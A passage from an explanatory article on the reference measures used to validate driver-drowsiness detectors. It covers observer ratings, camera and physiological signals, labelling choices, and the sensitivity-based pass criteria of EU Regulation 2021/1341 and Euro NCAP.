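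Two drivers are too few to show how well the models would work on other people. The comparison also favoured the camera, because the reference was an observer's judgement of the driver's face. If a driver yawned but steered perfectly, or steered badly with a blank expression, the camera had a much better chance of matching the observer. The camera's closer match to the observer therefore doesn't show that it is better at detecting sleepiness.

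### Observers who watch the driver's face

In naturalistic driving studies, volunteers make their usual journeys in cars fitted with cameras, often for six months to a year. Asking them to rate their fatigue every five minutes would make those journeys much less natural, so researchers often have observers watch the recordings afterwards and look for signs such as long eye closures, yawning, stretching and a nodding head.

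Ahlstrom and colleagues tested whether observers' ratings match drivers' own ratings. They showed 54 one-minute clips of motorway drivers to 40 people with no previous training in the method. The observers first practised on ten clips, learning the driver's own rating after each one. They then judged every driver as alert, sleepy or very sleepy. The researchers grouped the drivers' KSS ratings into the same levels: 1–5 was alert, 6–7 sleepy and 8–9 very sleepy. Each level made up a third of the clips.

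| Driver's own rating | Observer chose alert | Observer chose sleepy | Observer chose very sleepy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 339 | 262 | 118 |
| Sleepy | 218 | 305 | 197 |
| Very sleepy | 174 | 294 | 252 |

The observers matched the drivers in 896 of 2,159 judgements, or 41.5%. Someone who guessed would have matched them in about a third.

Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for such lucky matches. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

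κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of clips at each level multiplied by the share of judgements at that level, summed over all levels. Here it is 0.333, so kappa is (0.415 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.12. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa counts all mismatches equally, which slightly understates these observers' performance because most of their errors were by only one level. They confused "alert" with "very sleepy" in 14% of judgements, compared with 20% expected by chance. Counting one-level errors as half correct raises kappa to about 0.17, so the observers could detect the drivers' sleepiness, but only slightly.

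The observers also disagreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.19 between pairs. Their confidence was almost unrelated to whether their ratings matched the driver's own. Darkness also influenced their judgements. They called drivers alert 419 times in daytime clips but only 312 times in night-time clips, even though both sets had the same mix of self-ratings. At night, they chose the middle level in nearly all of the cases that made up the difference, and they chose "very sleepy" about as often as by day.

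The video may have been part of the problem, since the pictures measured only 352 by 288 pixels and a driver can easily go a minute without yawning. But poor video can't explain everything. In an earlier study, observers rode in the car and still caught only 28% of the changes in the drivers' own ratings of their sleepiness, though they did follow its general rise and fall. People in laboratory experiments have been able to pick out sleep-deprived faces from photographs, but drivers who are fighting sleep may hide some of the signs visible there.

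### Experts who agreed on the wrong video

The results were so weak that Ahlstrom and colleagues made a second test as easy as they could. They used better recordings of four bus drivers, in colour and in daylight, and showed ten human-factors researchers two half-minute clips of each driver. The driver had given a KSS rating of 4 or less in one clip and 8 or 9 in the other. The researchers only had to say in which clip the driver was sleepy.

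| Driver | Experts who chose the right clip | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 51% |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 40% |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 42% |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 33% |

The experts were right in 14 of 40 answers (35%), while chance would have given about 50%. The test involved only four drivers, and the ten answers about each driver were not independent, so the result does not prove that experts do worse than chance.

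A few minutes after the "sleepy" clip, the second driver fell into a microsleep and nearly hit the road barrier, yet all ten experts had picked the other clip. The self-rating is hard to blame in this case. The first driver later admitted to rating herself 8 instead of 9 because she feared that the researchers would stop the drive. When Ahlstrom and colleagues talked to the experts afterwards, the experts' main difficulty seemed to be telling sleepiness from boredom.

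Earlier studies had reported good agreement between observers. Wierwille and Ellsworth, who introduced the method for drivers in 1994, found that trained raters were consistent with themselves and with each other. They thought it impossible to know a driver's true sleepiness, so they compared each rater with the average of the raters. The ten experts would have scored 100% on the second driver by that standard, but they scored zero when compared with the driver's own rating. They would get this result if they all tended to mistake boredom for sleepiness.

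*Towards a Reliable Ground Truth for Drowsiness* (2020) used videos of 30 people in a simulator to test how often observers need to rate a driver. Observers could often make a fifth as many ratings and get much the same result. Comparing the two sets of ratings can therefore save a great deal of work, but it cannot show that either set was right.

Japanese researchers often use a five-level scale that describes the face in more detail. At level 1 the eyes move quickly and often, at level 2 they move more slowly and the lips are parted, and at level 5 the eyelids are closing and the head tips back and forth. In *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images*, Nomura, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) had five raters use the scale on videos of ten young adults in a simulator. They report an intraclass correlation of 0.92, which suggests excellent agreement, but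 a kappa of 0.29, which suggests rather poor agreement.

Both figures can be right. The 0.92 is for the average of all five raters, and averaging cancels out much of their individual error. The figure for a single rater is about 0.70. This statistic also gives credit for near misses, whereas the version of kappa used counts a 3 and a 4 as a disagreement. So the raters broadly agreed on which moments looked drowsier but often differed over the exact level. The kappa is therefore more relevant to judging whether a driver has crossed a particular threshold.

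The Japanese scale has some outside support. Nomura and colleagues cite work by Uchiyama and colleagues in which its ratings correlated significantly with KSS ratings, EEG and driving performance. This kind of evidence, which studies that only compare raters lack, is a reason not to dismiss all observers on the basis of the Swedish results. But a significant correlation can still be too weak for judging one driver at one moment.

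Nomura and colleagues collected no self-ratings or EEG. They used the observers' ratings to train a neural network to recognise drowsiness from a single infrared picture of the face. Its accuracy in separating level 1 from the other levels averaged 91% and was above 90% for eight of the ten people, but for one person it was 47%, slightly below chance. The researchers hoped the network would detect changes in blood flow under the skin, but it relied mostly on the area around the eyes, and they accept that it may partly have learned to spot blinks and drooping lids. The observers had also looked for those signs, so the network may mainly have learned to reproduce their ratings.

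### Cameras that adapt to one driver

The MEDIATOR project trained its camera system on drivers' own ratings instead of observers'. Its volunteers drove on real roads by day and at night, when they were short of sleep. The system predicted whether a driver would give a KSS rating of at least 7. A general version was right 76% of the time. A version trained on one driver's data from one day and tested on her data from another was right 90% of the time, and its estimates of her rating were off by 0.7 points on average.

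Accuracy also depends on how many of the recordings come from alert drivers. If 70% did, a system that never gave a warning would be 70% accurate. Even so, the gain from fitting the system to each driver is large, which makes sense because people look sleepy in different ways. Ahlström and colleagues think some form of personal adjustment is crucial, though they expect it to make the system less convenient and less acceptable to drivers.

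The gain may also arise because the system learns how a driver uses the scale, as well as what she looks like when she is sleepy. If she gives a 6 in a state that most people would call an 8, a personal version can learn to predict 6 too. Its accuracy against her ratings would improve, but it would not detect her sleepiness any better. If she has stopped noticing her sleepiness after weeks of short nights, the system could also learn to underrate it.

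Results can look different when a system is judged against another reference. The MEDIATOR guidelines describe one commercial system as among the best validated. When researchers compared its warnings with lane departures, its sensitivity was 23% and its specificity 96%, so it rarely gave a false alarm but missed more than three-quarters of the departures. Some of those departures may not have been caused by sleepiness.

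The project was less successful at detecting discomfort from the face. In two simulator studies, 81 people sat in an automated car that drove up close behind a lorry. On average they pressed and stretched their lips, pushed their heads back, raised their inner eyebrows and closed their eyes less. The pattern was stable for the group, but it did not reliably show whether a particular person was uncomfortable at a particular moment. People reacted at different times and to different degrees, and some may have made quite different faces.

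A measure can show a clear effect across a group and still be unreliable for individuals. Suppose, as an invented example, that discomfort raises a score for eyebrow movement by half a standard deviation and all other variation is random. In 81 people, the average rise would be more than three times its standard error, which is clear evidence of an effect. But a system that compared one comfortable and one uncomfortable recording of the same person would correctly identify the uncomfortable one only about 64% of the time. In its later experiments, MEDIATOR stopped trying to detect discomfort from faces and instead predicted it from the traffic situation.

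### Light, glasses and automation

Outside the laboratory, many things can look like fatigue or hide it. Drivers squint in strong sunlight, which narrows the gap between their eyelids. When they look down at the dashboard, a camera near the rear-view mirror may capture only their eyelids. A camera on the steering column has a better view of the eyes, but the driver's arms can block it. It may also miss part of the face if the driver is very short or tall. Infrared cameras work in the dark and through most sunglasses, but some lenses block or reflect infrared light.

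Better cameras will solve some of these problems, but not those that come from the driver's behaviour. The developers MEDIATOR interviewed said that slow eye movements and long eyelid closures can also be signs of heavy mental load or alcohol. The software may therefore misclassify a driver as tired when she is thinking hard about an argument at work. This may not matter much for road safety, as she probably shouldn't be driving in that state anyway, but advice to stop for a nap would not help her.

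Published accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well detectors handle all this in a car. *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection* (Salas Yupanqui, Llanque Tipo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found none that had tested its system on the kind of computer a car would carry. The review's search terms did not mention such hardware, and it included only open-access articles, so it may have missed studies that ran such tests.

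Crosswinds, bends and worn road surfaces also affect steering, and it is now disappearing as a source of evidence as cars take over more of the driving. A car that keeps itself in its lane follows a steady path even if the driver is asleep. On MEDIATOR's night drives, people felt slightly sleepier when the car did part of the driving, so the steering data became less useful when drivers needed more monitoring. Cameras can still record the eyes and face, but in more highly automated cars, where drivers may do other things, a laptop or phone can block the view.

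## Judging driver fatigue from brain and heart signals

Electrodes on a driver's skin keep recording when a laptop hides her face or the car steers itself, and she can't easily suppress the signals they record. In *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection*, El Sahmarany, Alkhaldi and Alzahrani (2026) express the common view that physiological signals indicate fatigue earlier and more directly than blinking or grip on the wheel. These signals are closer to the bodily processes behind sleepiness, but researchers still have to decide which signals indicate sleepiness, and they usually do so with self-ratings, driving errors or hours awake.

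### What the electrodes record

An EEG measures the tiny voltage between an electrode on the scalp and another on the earlobe or elsewhere on the head. A computer separates the signal into rhythms of different speeds and calculates the strength of each. Li and Chung (2022), in *Electroencephalogram-Based Approaches for Driver Drowsiness Detection and Management*, describe how these rhythms usually change. Beta (12 to 30 cycles a second) weakens as a driver gets sleepy. Alpha (8 to 12) becomes strong when she is relaxed with her eyes closed. As she falls asleep, both fade and theta (4 to 7) becomes dominant. Weak alpha can therefore mean that she is wide awake or already asleep, so analysts have to look at the other rhythms too.

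Many systems that use a single EEG signal record it from the back of the head, over the area that processes vision. Li and Chung explain that drooping eyelids reduce the input to this area, which increases alpha activity. These electrodes therefore partly measure the effect of drooping eyelids, which a camera can also see.

Electrooculography (EOG) records eye and eyelid movements with electrodes placed around the eyes. The front of the eyeball is slightly positive compared with the back, so the voltage at the electrodes changes when the eye turns or the lid slides over it. EOG shows blinks and the slow rolling eye movements that often come before sleep. PERCLOS, the share of time that the eyes are nearly closed, does not measure those rolling movements.

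Electrodes on the chest record the heartbeat (electrocardiography, or ECG). Fatigue researchers mostly study heart-rate variability, which is how much the time between beats changes. One common measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between beats. If four successive gaps last 800, 850, 790 and 860 milliseconds, their standard deviation is about 30 milliseconds. Another common measure uses only the changes from one gap to the next, here 50, −60 and 70 milliseconds. Squaring these, averaging them and taking the square root gives about 61 milliseconds.

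The balance between the nerves that speed up the heart and those that slow it down shifts as alertness falls, but it also shifts with caffeine, meals and posture. Heart-rate variability is also slow to measure. Li and Chung give a minimum recording time of three minutes and a usual time of five, and a microsleep of a few seconds would hardly show up in a five-minute average. For EEG, the most common recording time is one minute, used by about a quarter of systems, and many others use 30 seconds or less.

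### The Karolinska drowsiness score

The Karolinska drowsiness score turns EEG and EOG recordings into a percentage, unlike the KSS, which is a self-rating. A scorer divides the recording into short stretches, called epochs, and works out how much of each one contains alpha activity, theta activity or slow eye movements. If these signs take up 5 seconds of a 20-second epoch, for example, the score is 25%.

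*Driver impairment at night and its relation to physiological sleepiness* (2008) tested the score on 19 people who drove for 45 minutes in an advanced moving simulator. When the score reached 20%, the drivers' position in the lane varied significantly more, and their blinks changed in average length and variability. At 30% or above, they were also more likely to leave their lane, defined as two wheels touching the markings. The researchers concluded that the score is a reasonable way to estimate physiological sleepiness at the wheel.

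The lane results are good evidence because the electrodes do not measure the car's position. The blink results are weaker evidence because the eye electrodes probably supplied both the blink lengths and part of the score. The thresholds are averages for a small group. Younger drivers were more sensitive to sleepiness, so a score of 30% may mean more danger for a 20-year-old than for a 50-year-old.

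The researchers wanted the score to serve as a reference for testing devices that detect sleepiness. Many of those devices monitor blinks or lane position, which the researchers had also used to check the score. This overlap does not disqualify the score, since people first trusted thermoscopes in a similar way, after finding that they mostly agreed with touch. But because of the overlap, the study cannot show that the score is more accurate than blinks or lane position. When the score and a blink detector disagree, researchers need further evidence to decide which is wrong.

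### Why a brain signal still needs a label

The Karolinska drowsiness score uses a fixed rule, whereas most newer systems use machine learning. Researchers give a program many recordings that they have labelled alert or drowsy, and the program finds the patterns that best separate the two. It learns to predict the label, even if the label is a poor guide to sleepiness. Researchers also need labels to train probes that read the internal activations of AI models.

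Li and Chung list at least 22 kinds of label from earlier EEG research. They consider self-ratings unreliable and criticise studies that wait for the first stage of sleep, because by then the driver may already have crashed. They prefer PERCLOS, which they believe is the only label that researchers have verified in real driving. Two of the EEG systems in their review were trained on PERCLOS labels and reached accuracies of about 84% and 88%.

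Training a program on PERCLOS makes little sense if the purpose of EEG is to measure sleepiness more closely than a camera can. Suppose a driver is nearly asleep with her eyes open. PERCLOS labels her alert, so the program learns to classify her as alert too, even if her EEG shows a lot of theta activity. A program that fits the PERCLOS labels more closely will also reproduce more of these mistakes.

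### PERCLOS against EEG

Other researchers have instead proposed using EEG and EOG as the reference for judging PERCLOS. In *Determination of Driver's Hypovigilance from Biosignals* (Sommer, Golz and colleagues, 2009), 16 young volunteers drove a simulator through two nights, with eight 40-minute drives a night. A program then classified their fatigue as slight or strong, using either PERCLOS or the combined EEG and EOG signals.

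The researchers did this twice with different labels. The first set applied a cutoff of 7 to the KSS self-ratings that drivers gave aloud every two minutes. The second was based on how much the car's lane position changed from one measurement to the next.

| Signal | Error with KSS labels | Error with lane labels |
|---|---|---|
| EEG and EOG combined | About 13% | About 10% |
| PERCLOS | 32–34% | 26–30% |

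EEG and EOG did much better with both labels, so their advantage probably didn't come from a quirk of one label. All the errors were lower with the lane labels, even though the drivers and recordings were the same. Sommer and colleagues suggest that the volunteers, who were not professional drivers, had trouble judging their own alertness. The lane labels may also be easier to predict, so the lower error rates can't show which label is closer to the driver's real state.

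These error rates probably make both methods look more accurate than they are. The researchers chose the settings that gave the lowest errors on the test data. They also divided the recordings at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the training data usually included other parts of the same person's night. When they tested the program on people who were not in the training data, the errors of the combined signals varied widely. They came close to the best results for only one of the 16 people with KSS labels and four with lane labels.

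The program also received more data from the combined signals, by a rough count 200 numbers for each stretch of EEG and EOG, compared with 20 for PERCLOS. With KSS labels, the signal for vertical eye movements had relatively high errors when used alone, as PERCLOS did. Some of the combined signals' advantage may therefore come from how many there are, rather than from their being closer to the brain.

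A later paper on the overnight experiments, *PERCLOS* (Trutschel, Sirois and colleagues, 2011), supports this. It compared three commercial eye trackers and found errors of 26% to 35% when the program received only PERCLOS. Errors fell when the program received the eye tracker's full output, so the trackers had evidently recorded useful information that PERCLOS leaves out. EEG and EOG still gave lower errors.

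These results contradict those of the 1998 experiment by Dinges and colleagues, in which PERCLOS followed lapses on the PVT more closely than EEG did. Trutschel and colleagues think the 1998 result should have raised questions, because EEG reflects brain activity directly. This argument is weak, because a direct signal can still be a poor predictor if researchers analyse it badly or if most of it is unrelated to sleepiness.

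A better explanation is that the two groups used different references. Closed eyes can directly cause a lapse on the PVT, which gives PERCLOS an advantage when lapses are the reference. The newer studies also used more flexible methods to analyse the EEG. The overnight volunteers took a five-minute PVT in every session, so the researchers could have tested their signals against lapses too and shown how much of the disagreement comes from the reference. But both papers give results only for KSS ratings and lane position.

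### How much the reference changes the result

Watling, Hasan and Larue's *Sensitivity and Specificity of the Driver Sleepiness Detection Methods using Physiological Signals* reviews 21 studies published up to September 2020. It reports sensitivities from 39% to 98.8% and specificities from 73% to 98.9%, and some of the studies' secondary results are lower still.

| Signals | How researchers defined fatigue | Sensitivity | Specificity |
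|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Last two minutes of a drive, compared with the first two | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| EEG, EOG and ECG | KSS of 8 or more, compared with 6 or less | 86.5% | 95.7% |
| Blinks and lane position (study A) | KSS of 8 or more | 73% | 71% |
| Blinks and lane position (study A) | Crossing a line | 23% | 99% |
| ECG (study B) | Observer's rating | 59% | 98% |
| ECG (study B) | Sleep-deprived | 62% | 88% |

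Most of these studies differ in too many ways to compare fairly, but the results within study A come from the same 13 people in the same simulator. The system, developed by Åkerstedt and colleagues, detected 73% of the periods that drivers rated as severely sleepy but only 23% of the periods in which they crossed a line. A stricter alarm threshold for line crossings probably explains only part of the gap. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% for an alarm that sounds at random, and they added up to 144% for sleepiness and 122% for line crossings. The system predicted line crossings poorly even though one of its inputs was how much the car wandered in its lane.

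Only six of the 21 studies in the review had both a sensitivity and a specificity above 90%. All six defined drivers as alert before or at the start of a drive, and as fatigued at the end or afterwards.

This is a much easier task than watching a driver continuously. The researchers left out the middle of the drive, when a driver may be slightly sleepy or may become sleepy and recover. Other things also change over a long drive, including the driver's posture and how well the electrodes touch her skin. A program could use those changes to recognise the end of the drive without detecting sleepiness. Watling and colleagues think such designs have extremely limited practical value. They also found no study that had retested a system with high sensitivity or specificity on completely new people.

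### Hours awake as a label

Researchers can also induce fatigue and use the experimental condition as the label. Duverger, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Vigilance While Driving*, kept 12 healthy young adults awake for 30 hours. The participants sat in dim light, ate identical snacks every hour and drove a simulator for half an hour every two hours. The researchers labelled the first drive "Rested" and the last, after at least 22 hours awake, "Tired", and left out the drives in between. Four programs that used only heart-rate variability matched five-minute stretches to the right drive 86% to 91% of the time, even for people whose data they had not been trained on.

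Hours awake are an attractive label because experimenters know them exactly, without relying on the driver's honesty, an observer's impression or the car's position.

But hours awake are a cause of sleepiness, and Van Dongen and colleagues found that the same number of hours affects people differently. In the new experiment, the participants were fairly similar when rested but differed much more when tired. The table gives their averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

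| Measure | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| KSS rating | 4.25 (1.55) | 7.75 (1.71) |
| Reaction time on the PVT | 292 ms (19) | 353 ms (75) |
| Wandering in the lane | 22 cm (6) | 47 cm (36) |

On the last drive, which the researchers had labelled "Tired", the highest and lowest KSS ratings were six points apart. The scale stops at 9, so at least one driver gave a rating of 3 ("alert") or lower. That driver may have misjudged their own state or coped unusually well. The label is the same in either case because it depends only on the time since the driver last slept.

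Such labels can penalise a good detector. Suppose two of the 12 people were not sleepy on their last drive. A perfect sleepiness detector would classify those two drives as "Rested" and score 22 out of 24, or 92%. A device that detected only the effects of sitting for many hours would score 100%. Duverger and colleagues accept that the body clock and repeated driving may have contributed to the differences between the two drives.

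Researchers also cannot solve the problem by finding out who is resistant to sleep loss in general. Watling and colleagues cite work by Leproult and colleagues, who found that people differ consistently in both felt and measured alertness during sleep deprivation. The two were unrelated, so someone who feels fine after a night awake may still react slowly.

Duverger and colleagues also rescaled each person's heart measurements against that person's own average, apparently across both drives. The programs then mainly had to learn whether each measurement rises or falls after a long time awake. A car could not do the same for a new driver without first recording her both rested and exhausted.

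### Moving a detector to another kind of fatigue

Drivers can become sleepy after losing a night's sleep or on a dull road after lunch, and a detector trained on one kind of fatigue may not detect the other. *Generalizing ECG-based fatigue detection across fatigue-induction paradigms using deep learning* (Kralikova, Spanik and Babusiak, 2026) tests this with two models trained on ECG recordings from 14 people in a sleep-deprivation experiment. The researchers labelled recordings with KSS ratings of 1–3 "low" and those with ratings of 7–9 "high", and left out the rest. They then applied the models, without further training, to 20 other people who had driven for an hour in the early afternoon along an almost featureless virtual desert road.

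The first model used six summary measures of the heartbeat. The second also used the sequence of gaps between beats. The table gives the AUC and the balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Chance level is 0.5 for the AUC and 50% for balanced accuracy.

| Model | Test | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary measures | Sleep deprivation | 0.593 | 61.7% |
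| Summary measures | Monotonous drive | 0.766 | 65.6% |
| Sequence of beats | Sleep deprivation | 0.753 | 66.7% |
| Sequence of beats | Monotonous drive | 0.750 | 50.0% |

The results were modest even in the first experiment. Other researchers have reported accuracies above 98% on the same database, but Kralikova and colleagues made sure that nobody's recordings appeared in both the training and test data. They warn that other differences in method also make the figures hard to compare.

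The second model ranked people about as well on the new drive as on the old data, but its fixed alarm threshold no longer separated sleepier people from less sleepy ones. It flagged 12 of the 16 sleepier people and three of the four less sleepy ones. A developer would have to collect new labels to adjust the threshold for the new situation.

The less sleepy group had four people, so classifying one of them differently would have changed the balanced accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. The AUC is calculated from 64 pairs of people, and the two models' AUCs on the new drive, 0.766 and 0.750, differ by one pair.

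It is also unclear whether the type of fatigue caused the trouble. The experiments used different people, equipment and rating scales, and Kralikova and colleagues say their design can't separate these influences. The new labels also marked milder sleepiness. Participants counted as sleepier if they rated themselves 4 or more on the seven-point Stanford Sleepiness Scale, and 10 of the 16 who did so gave exactly 4, whereas the models had learned from people near the top of the KSS.

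Another result does not depend on where the researchers drew that line. All 20 people rated themselves sleepier after the drive than before it, but neither model's output differed significantly between the first and last ten minutes. Changes in the output were also unrelated to changes in the ratings. However, the second model's output correlated moderately with how sleepy people said they were at the start and end. These analyses were exploratory, but the model may have been detecting lasting differences between people. If so, it might identify drivers who tend to feel sleepy, but it could not warn a driver who was getting sleepier.

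## How European law tests drowsiness warnings against self-ratings

European regulators had to choose a reference measure before researchers had agreed on one, and they chose the driver's own rating. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out how manufacturers must show that a drowsiness warning works. Since 6 July 2022 it has applied to cars, vans, lorries and buses that can go faster than 70 km/h.

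The system must warn a driver whose sleepiness is equivalent to a KSS rating of 8 or above, and may warn one at 7. It must work without facial recognition or other biometric information. It normally monitors mainly the steering or the car's position in the lane, though manufacturers may add physiological measurements. So the test usually compares how people drive with how sleepy they say they are, and the two often don't match.

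Manufacturers run the test, on the road or in a simulator, because the Commission concluded that a programmable machine could not fully replace a sleepy person. They give the results to a technical service, an organisation that checks vehicles for the approval authority. The service also runs at least one test that the manufacturer designed to set off the warning. This second test confirms that the system responds to a certain way of driving, but not that sleepy people drive that way.

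### How ratings become hits and misses

The manufacturer needs at least ten drivers who had no part in developing the system. All receive the same training in the KSS. Once a driver rates herself 6 or higher, she gives a new rating about every five minutes, and each rating covers the five minutes before it. The Commission recommends muting the warning during the test so that it doesn't wake her up before her next rating.

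A warning counts as a true positive, or hit, if the driver's rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. Nothing that happens later in that drive counts. If the driver's rating rises to 8 or 9 and the system gives no warning, the result depends on her next rating.

| Successive ratings | System stays silent | System warns before the 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 8 | Miss | Hit |
| 6, 8, 7 | True negative, documented as an outlier | Hit |
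| 6, 8, 6 | Drive excluded as unreliable | Hit |

If the drive stops straight after a self-rating of 8, it counts as a miss. The Commission recommends more training for a driver who gives a sequence of ratings like 6, 8, 6.

Because the Commission fixed these rules in advance, they have an advantage over the practice of some developers interviewed for MEDIATOR, who adjusted or dropped ratings that looked wrong to them. Manufacturers must finish discarding data before any statistical analysis, and they must document the outliers and the reasons for excluding anyone. The technical service can ask for the raw data, including the excluded drives.

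The rules mainly check whether a driver's ratings are consistent over time, which is evidence that they are reliable but not that they are accurate. A driver who rates herself 6, 8 and then 6 may be right each time, since she could have been close to sleep, driven over a rumble strip and felt better for five minutes. A lorry driver who has stopped noticing his sleepiness after weeks of short nights may say 5 all night. His ratings are consistent, but because he never reaches 7, he produces neither a hit nor a miss. The manufacturer leaves him out of the results, so the test can't show whether the system would help drivers like him.

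The consistency check also applies only when the system gives no warning, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose 20 drivers each go from 6 to 8 once, and ten of them then drop back to 6. The system warns three of the drivers who stay at 8 and three of those who drop back, so it detects 6 of the 20 rises, or 30%. But the check excludes the seven drivers who dropped back without a warning. That leaves six hits and seven misses, for an official sensitivity of 6/13, or 46%.

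An audible warning gives some reason to treat the two cases differently. It may wake the driver up, so a lower rating afterwards is weak evidence of how she felt before. That reason doesn't apply when the warning is muted, and manufacturers could then exclude unstable ratings whether or not the system had warned.

Ratings of 7 also raise the official sensitivity. The law allows a warning at that level without requiring one, so a warning counts as a hit but the lack of one doesn't count as a miss. This is fair to manufacturers, but the official sensitivity can then exceed the share of sleepy drivers whom the system warns.

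### A pass mark of 40%

A system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40%, or if the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for its sensitivity is above 20%. The manufacturer calculates sensitivity for each driver before averaging, so a driver with one hit or miss counts as much as a driver with five.

The pass marks are lower for tests on open roads, by 5 percentage points for the average and 2.5 for the lower bound. Presumably the Commission expected detection to be harder there. The marks rise by the same amounts if drivers rate themselves less often than every 15 minutes. With ten drivers who each produce one hit or miss, and ratings every five minutes, the average criterion works like this:

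| Drivers warned | Average sensitivity | In a simulator | On an open road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | Fails | Fails |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | Fails | Passes |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | Passes | Passes |

A system can pass a simulator test even if it misses half of the drivers who say they are fighting sleep or close to it. The Commission wanted requirements that were "realistic and attainable", given how indirect the measurements are and how much sleepiness varies between people. A stricter pass mark would also hold manufacturers responsible for more of the errors in drivers' self-ratings.

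Ten drivers are too few to measure performance precisely. A system that warns 30% of sleepy drivers in the long run has about a 15% chance of passing in a simulator, where it must warn at least five of the ten, and about a 35% chance on an open road, where four are enough. A system that warns 50% would fail the simulator test about 38% of the time. These calculations assume that each driver produces one result and that the results are independent. Manufacturers can reduce the role of luck by testing more people, but the law doesn't require it.

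An average can also hide large differences between drivers. A system that always warned five of the ten drivers and never warned the others would pass. The Commission prefers the lower-bound criterion for this reason, although it allows a manufacturer to pass on the average alone. It says the lower-bound criterion ensures that, statistically, 95% of participants have a sensitivity above 20%.

### No limit on false alarms

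Neither criterion limits false alarms. The regulation defines false positives and true negatives, but the pass marks depend only on hits and misses. Manufacturers must design the system to "avoid or minimise" errors in real driving, though the regulation sets no numerical limit.

A system that warned constantly would therefore have a sensitivity of 100% for every driver and meet both numerical criteria, but its specificity would be zero. A technical service would almost certainly reject it, because manufacturers also have to show that their system monitors drowsiness accurately.

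A less extreme example is a timer that sounds every 20 minutes, whatever the driver is doing. Suppose drivers rate themselves 6, then 7, then 8, at five-minute intervals. Any warning in the ten minutes between the 6 and the 8 counts as a hit, because one of the ratings next to it is at least 7. The timer would sound during those ten minutes for about half of the drivers, so its sensitivity would be about 50%. It would break the rule that the system must analyse the driving, but it would have a good chance of reaching the pass mark. A sensitivity of 50% in this test is therefore not enough to show that a system detects sleepiness. Manufacturers would also have to report how often it warns alert drivers.

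The Commission does not explain why it set no limit on false alarms. False alarms are hard to identify with self-ratings, because drivers don't always notice how sleepy they are, but a limit based on these ratings would be no less reliable than the sensitivity requirement, which uses them too. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to keep false alarms down, since they annoy customers. Drivers may switch the warnings off, although they normally come back on when the car is next started.

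### Brain signals calibrated to a self-rating

Instead of the KSS, manufacturers may use a method that monitors the driver's state directly (the regulation gives EEG and PERCLOS as examples) or have sleep experts rate videos of the driver. But they must show that their threshold for drowsiness is equivalent to a self-rating of 8 on the KSS.

Suppose a manufacturer finds that volunteers who rate their sleepiness as 8 have an average Karolinska drowsiness score, measured by EEG, of 30%, and adopts 30% as its threshold. The EEG can then correct some individual mistakes, so a driver who rates herself 6 but scores 40% counts as drowsy. But it can't correct a mistake that all the volunteers share, because the manufacturer used their ratings to set the threshold. If they all rate themselves one point too low because they have slept badly for weeks, the threshold will be too high, and the test will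 treat some sleepy drivers as alert.

Thermometers eventually let people correct their judgements of heat, but the regulation has no step for using EEG to correct the KSS threshold. The Commission had a practical reason to set a common threshold, since manufacturers who could define drowsiness themselves might choose a definition that suited their product. A common threshold also makes the tests more comparable, even if nobody knows whether 8 is the right one.

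For video ratings, the manufacturer needs at least three experts who don't discuss the drivers until they have finished. Each expert must also reach a "concordance rate" of at least 0.70 on a training video. This rate measures how closely the expert's ratings follow the video's "true" drowsiness level. The Commission puts "true" in inverted commas and does not specify how to establish that level. If the level comes from another group of observers, experts could pass by learning to make the same mistakes as those observers.

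The regulation includes a rule for converting ratings from scales with fewer levels than the KSS. A level that corresponds to KSS ratings of 6 to 7 counts as 6, but a level that spans 6.5 to 8.5 counts as 8. A driver near the bottom of the second range therefore counts as drowsy, although she would probably rate herself 6 or 7 on the KSS. This makes results from different scales harder to compare.

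### Euro NCAP and the new UN regulation

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, uses almost the same threshold. Under its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a car can earn points if it detects drowsiness by the time the driver's KSS level is above 7, which means 8 on a whole-number scale. Manufacturers may use an equivalent metric suitable for assessing "risky levels of drowsiness", which could leave more room for a measure based on crash risk than the European regulation does. The system must work from 50 km/h, whereas the regulation requires automatic activation only above 70 km/h.

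Drowsiness is worth 2 of the 25 points for driver monitoring. A warning earns half a point, and the other 1.5 points are for changing how the car's safety systems respond. For example, the car may warn a drowsy driver of a collision or brake at least 200 milliseconds earlier than it would for an attentive one, and it must help the drowsy driver stay in lane. These changes probably bother a driver wrongly classified as drowsy less than repeated advice to take a break.

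Euro NCAP doesn't use self-ratings for more extreme states. It defines a microsleep as an eye closure of one to two seconds and sleep as a closure of at least three seconds. Laboratories can check these events from video alone, but only because Euro NCAP defines the states by a behavioural proxy. The definition doesn't cover a driver who falls asleep with her eyes partly open. Anderson and colleagues defined microsleeps by EEG instead, so the two methods could count different events in the same drive.

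Manufacturers also have to report the true positive rate, also called sensitivity. In guidance for an earlier protocol, *Driver Status Monitoring* (2022), Euro NCAP suggested that they could also give a false positive ratio when describing how well the system works with different drivers, glasses and lighting. That ratio would at least show whether a system warned almost everyone.

The European Commission corrected the French version of the regulation in October 2021 (*Rectificatif au règlement délégué (UE) 2021/1341*, 2021), but does not seem to have amended the test criteria since.

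The European regulation may now influence rules outside Europe. In March 2026, countries at the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted 35 to none to adopt a drowsiness regulation based on it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*. The working papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 182* include an Australian submission on improvements for a later version, dated October 2025, five months before the vote.

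## Estimating a measure's accuracy when no measure is perfect

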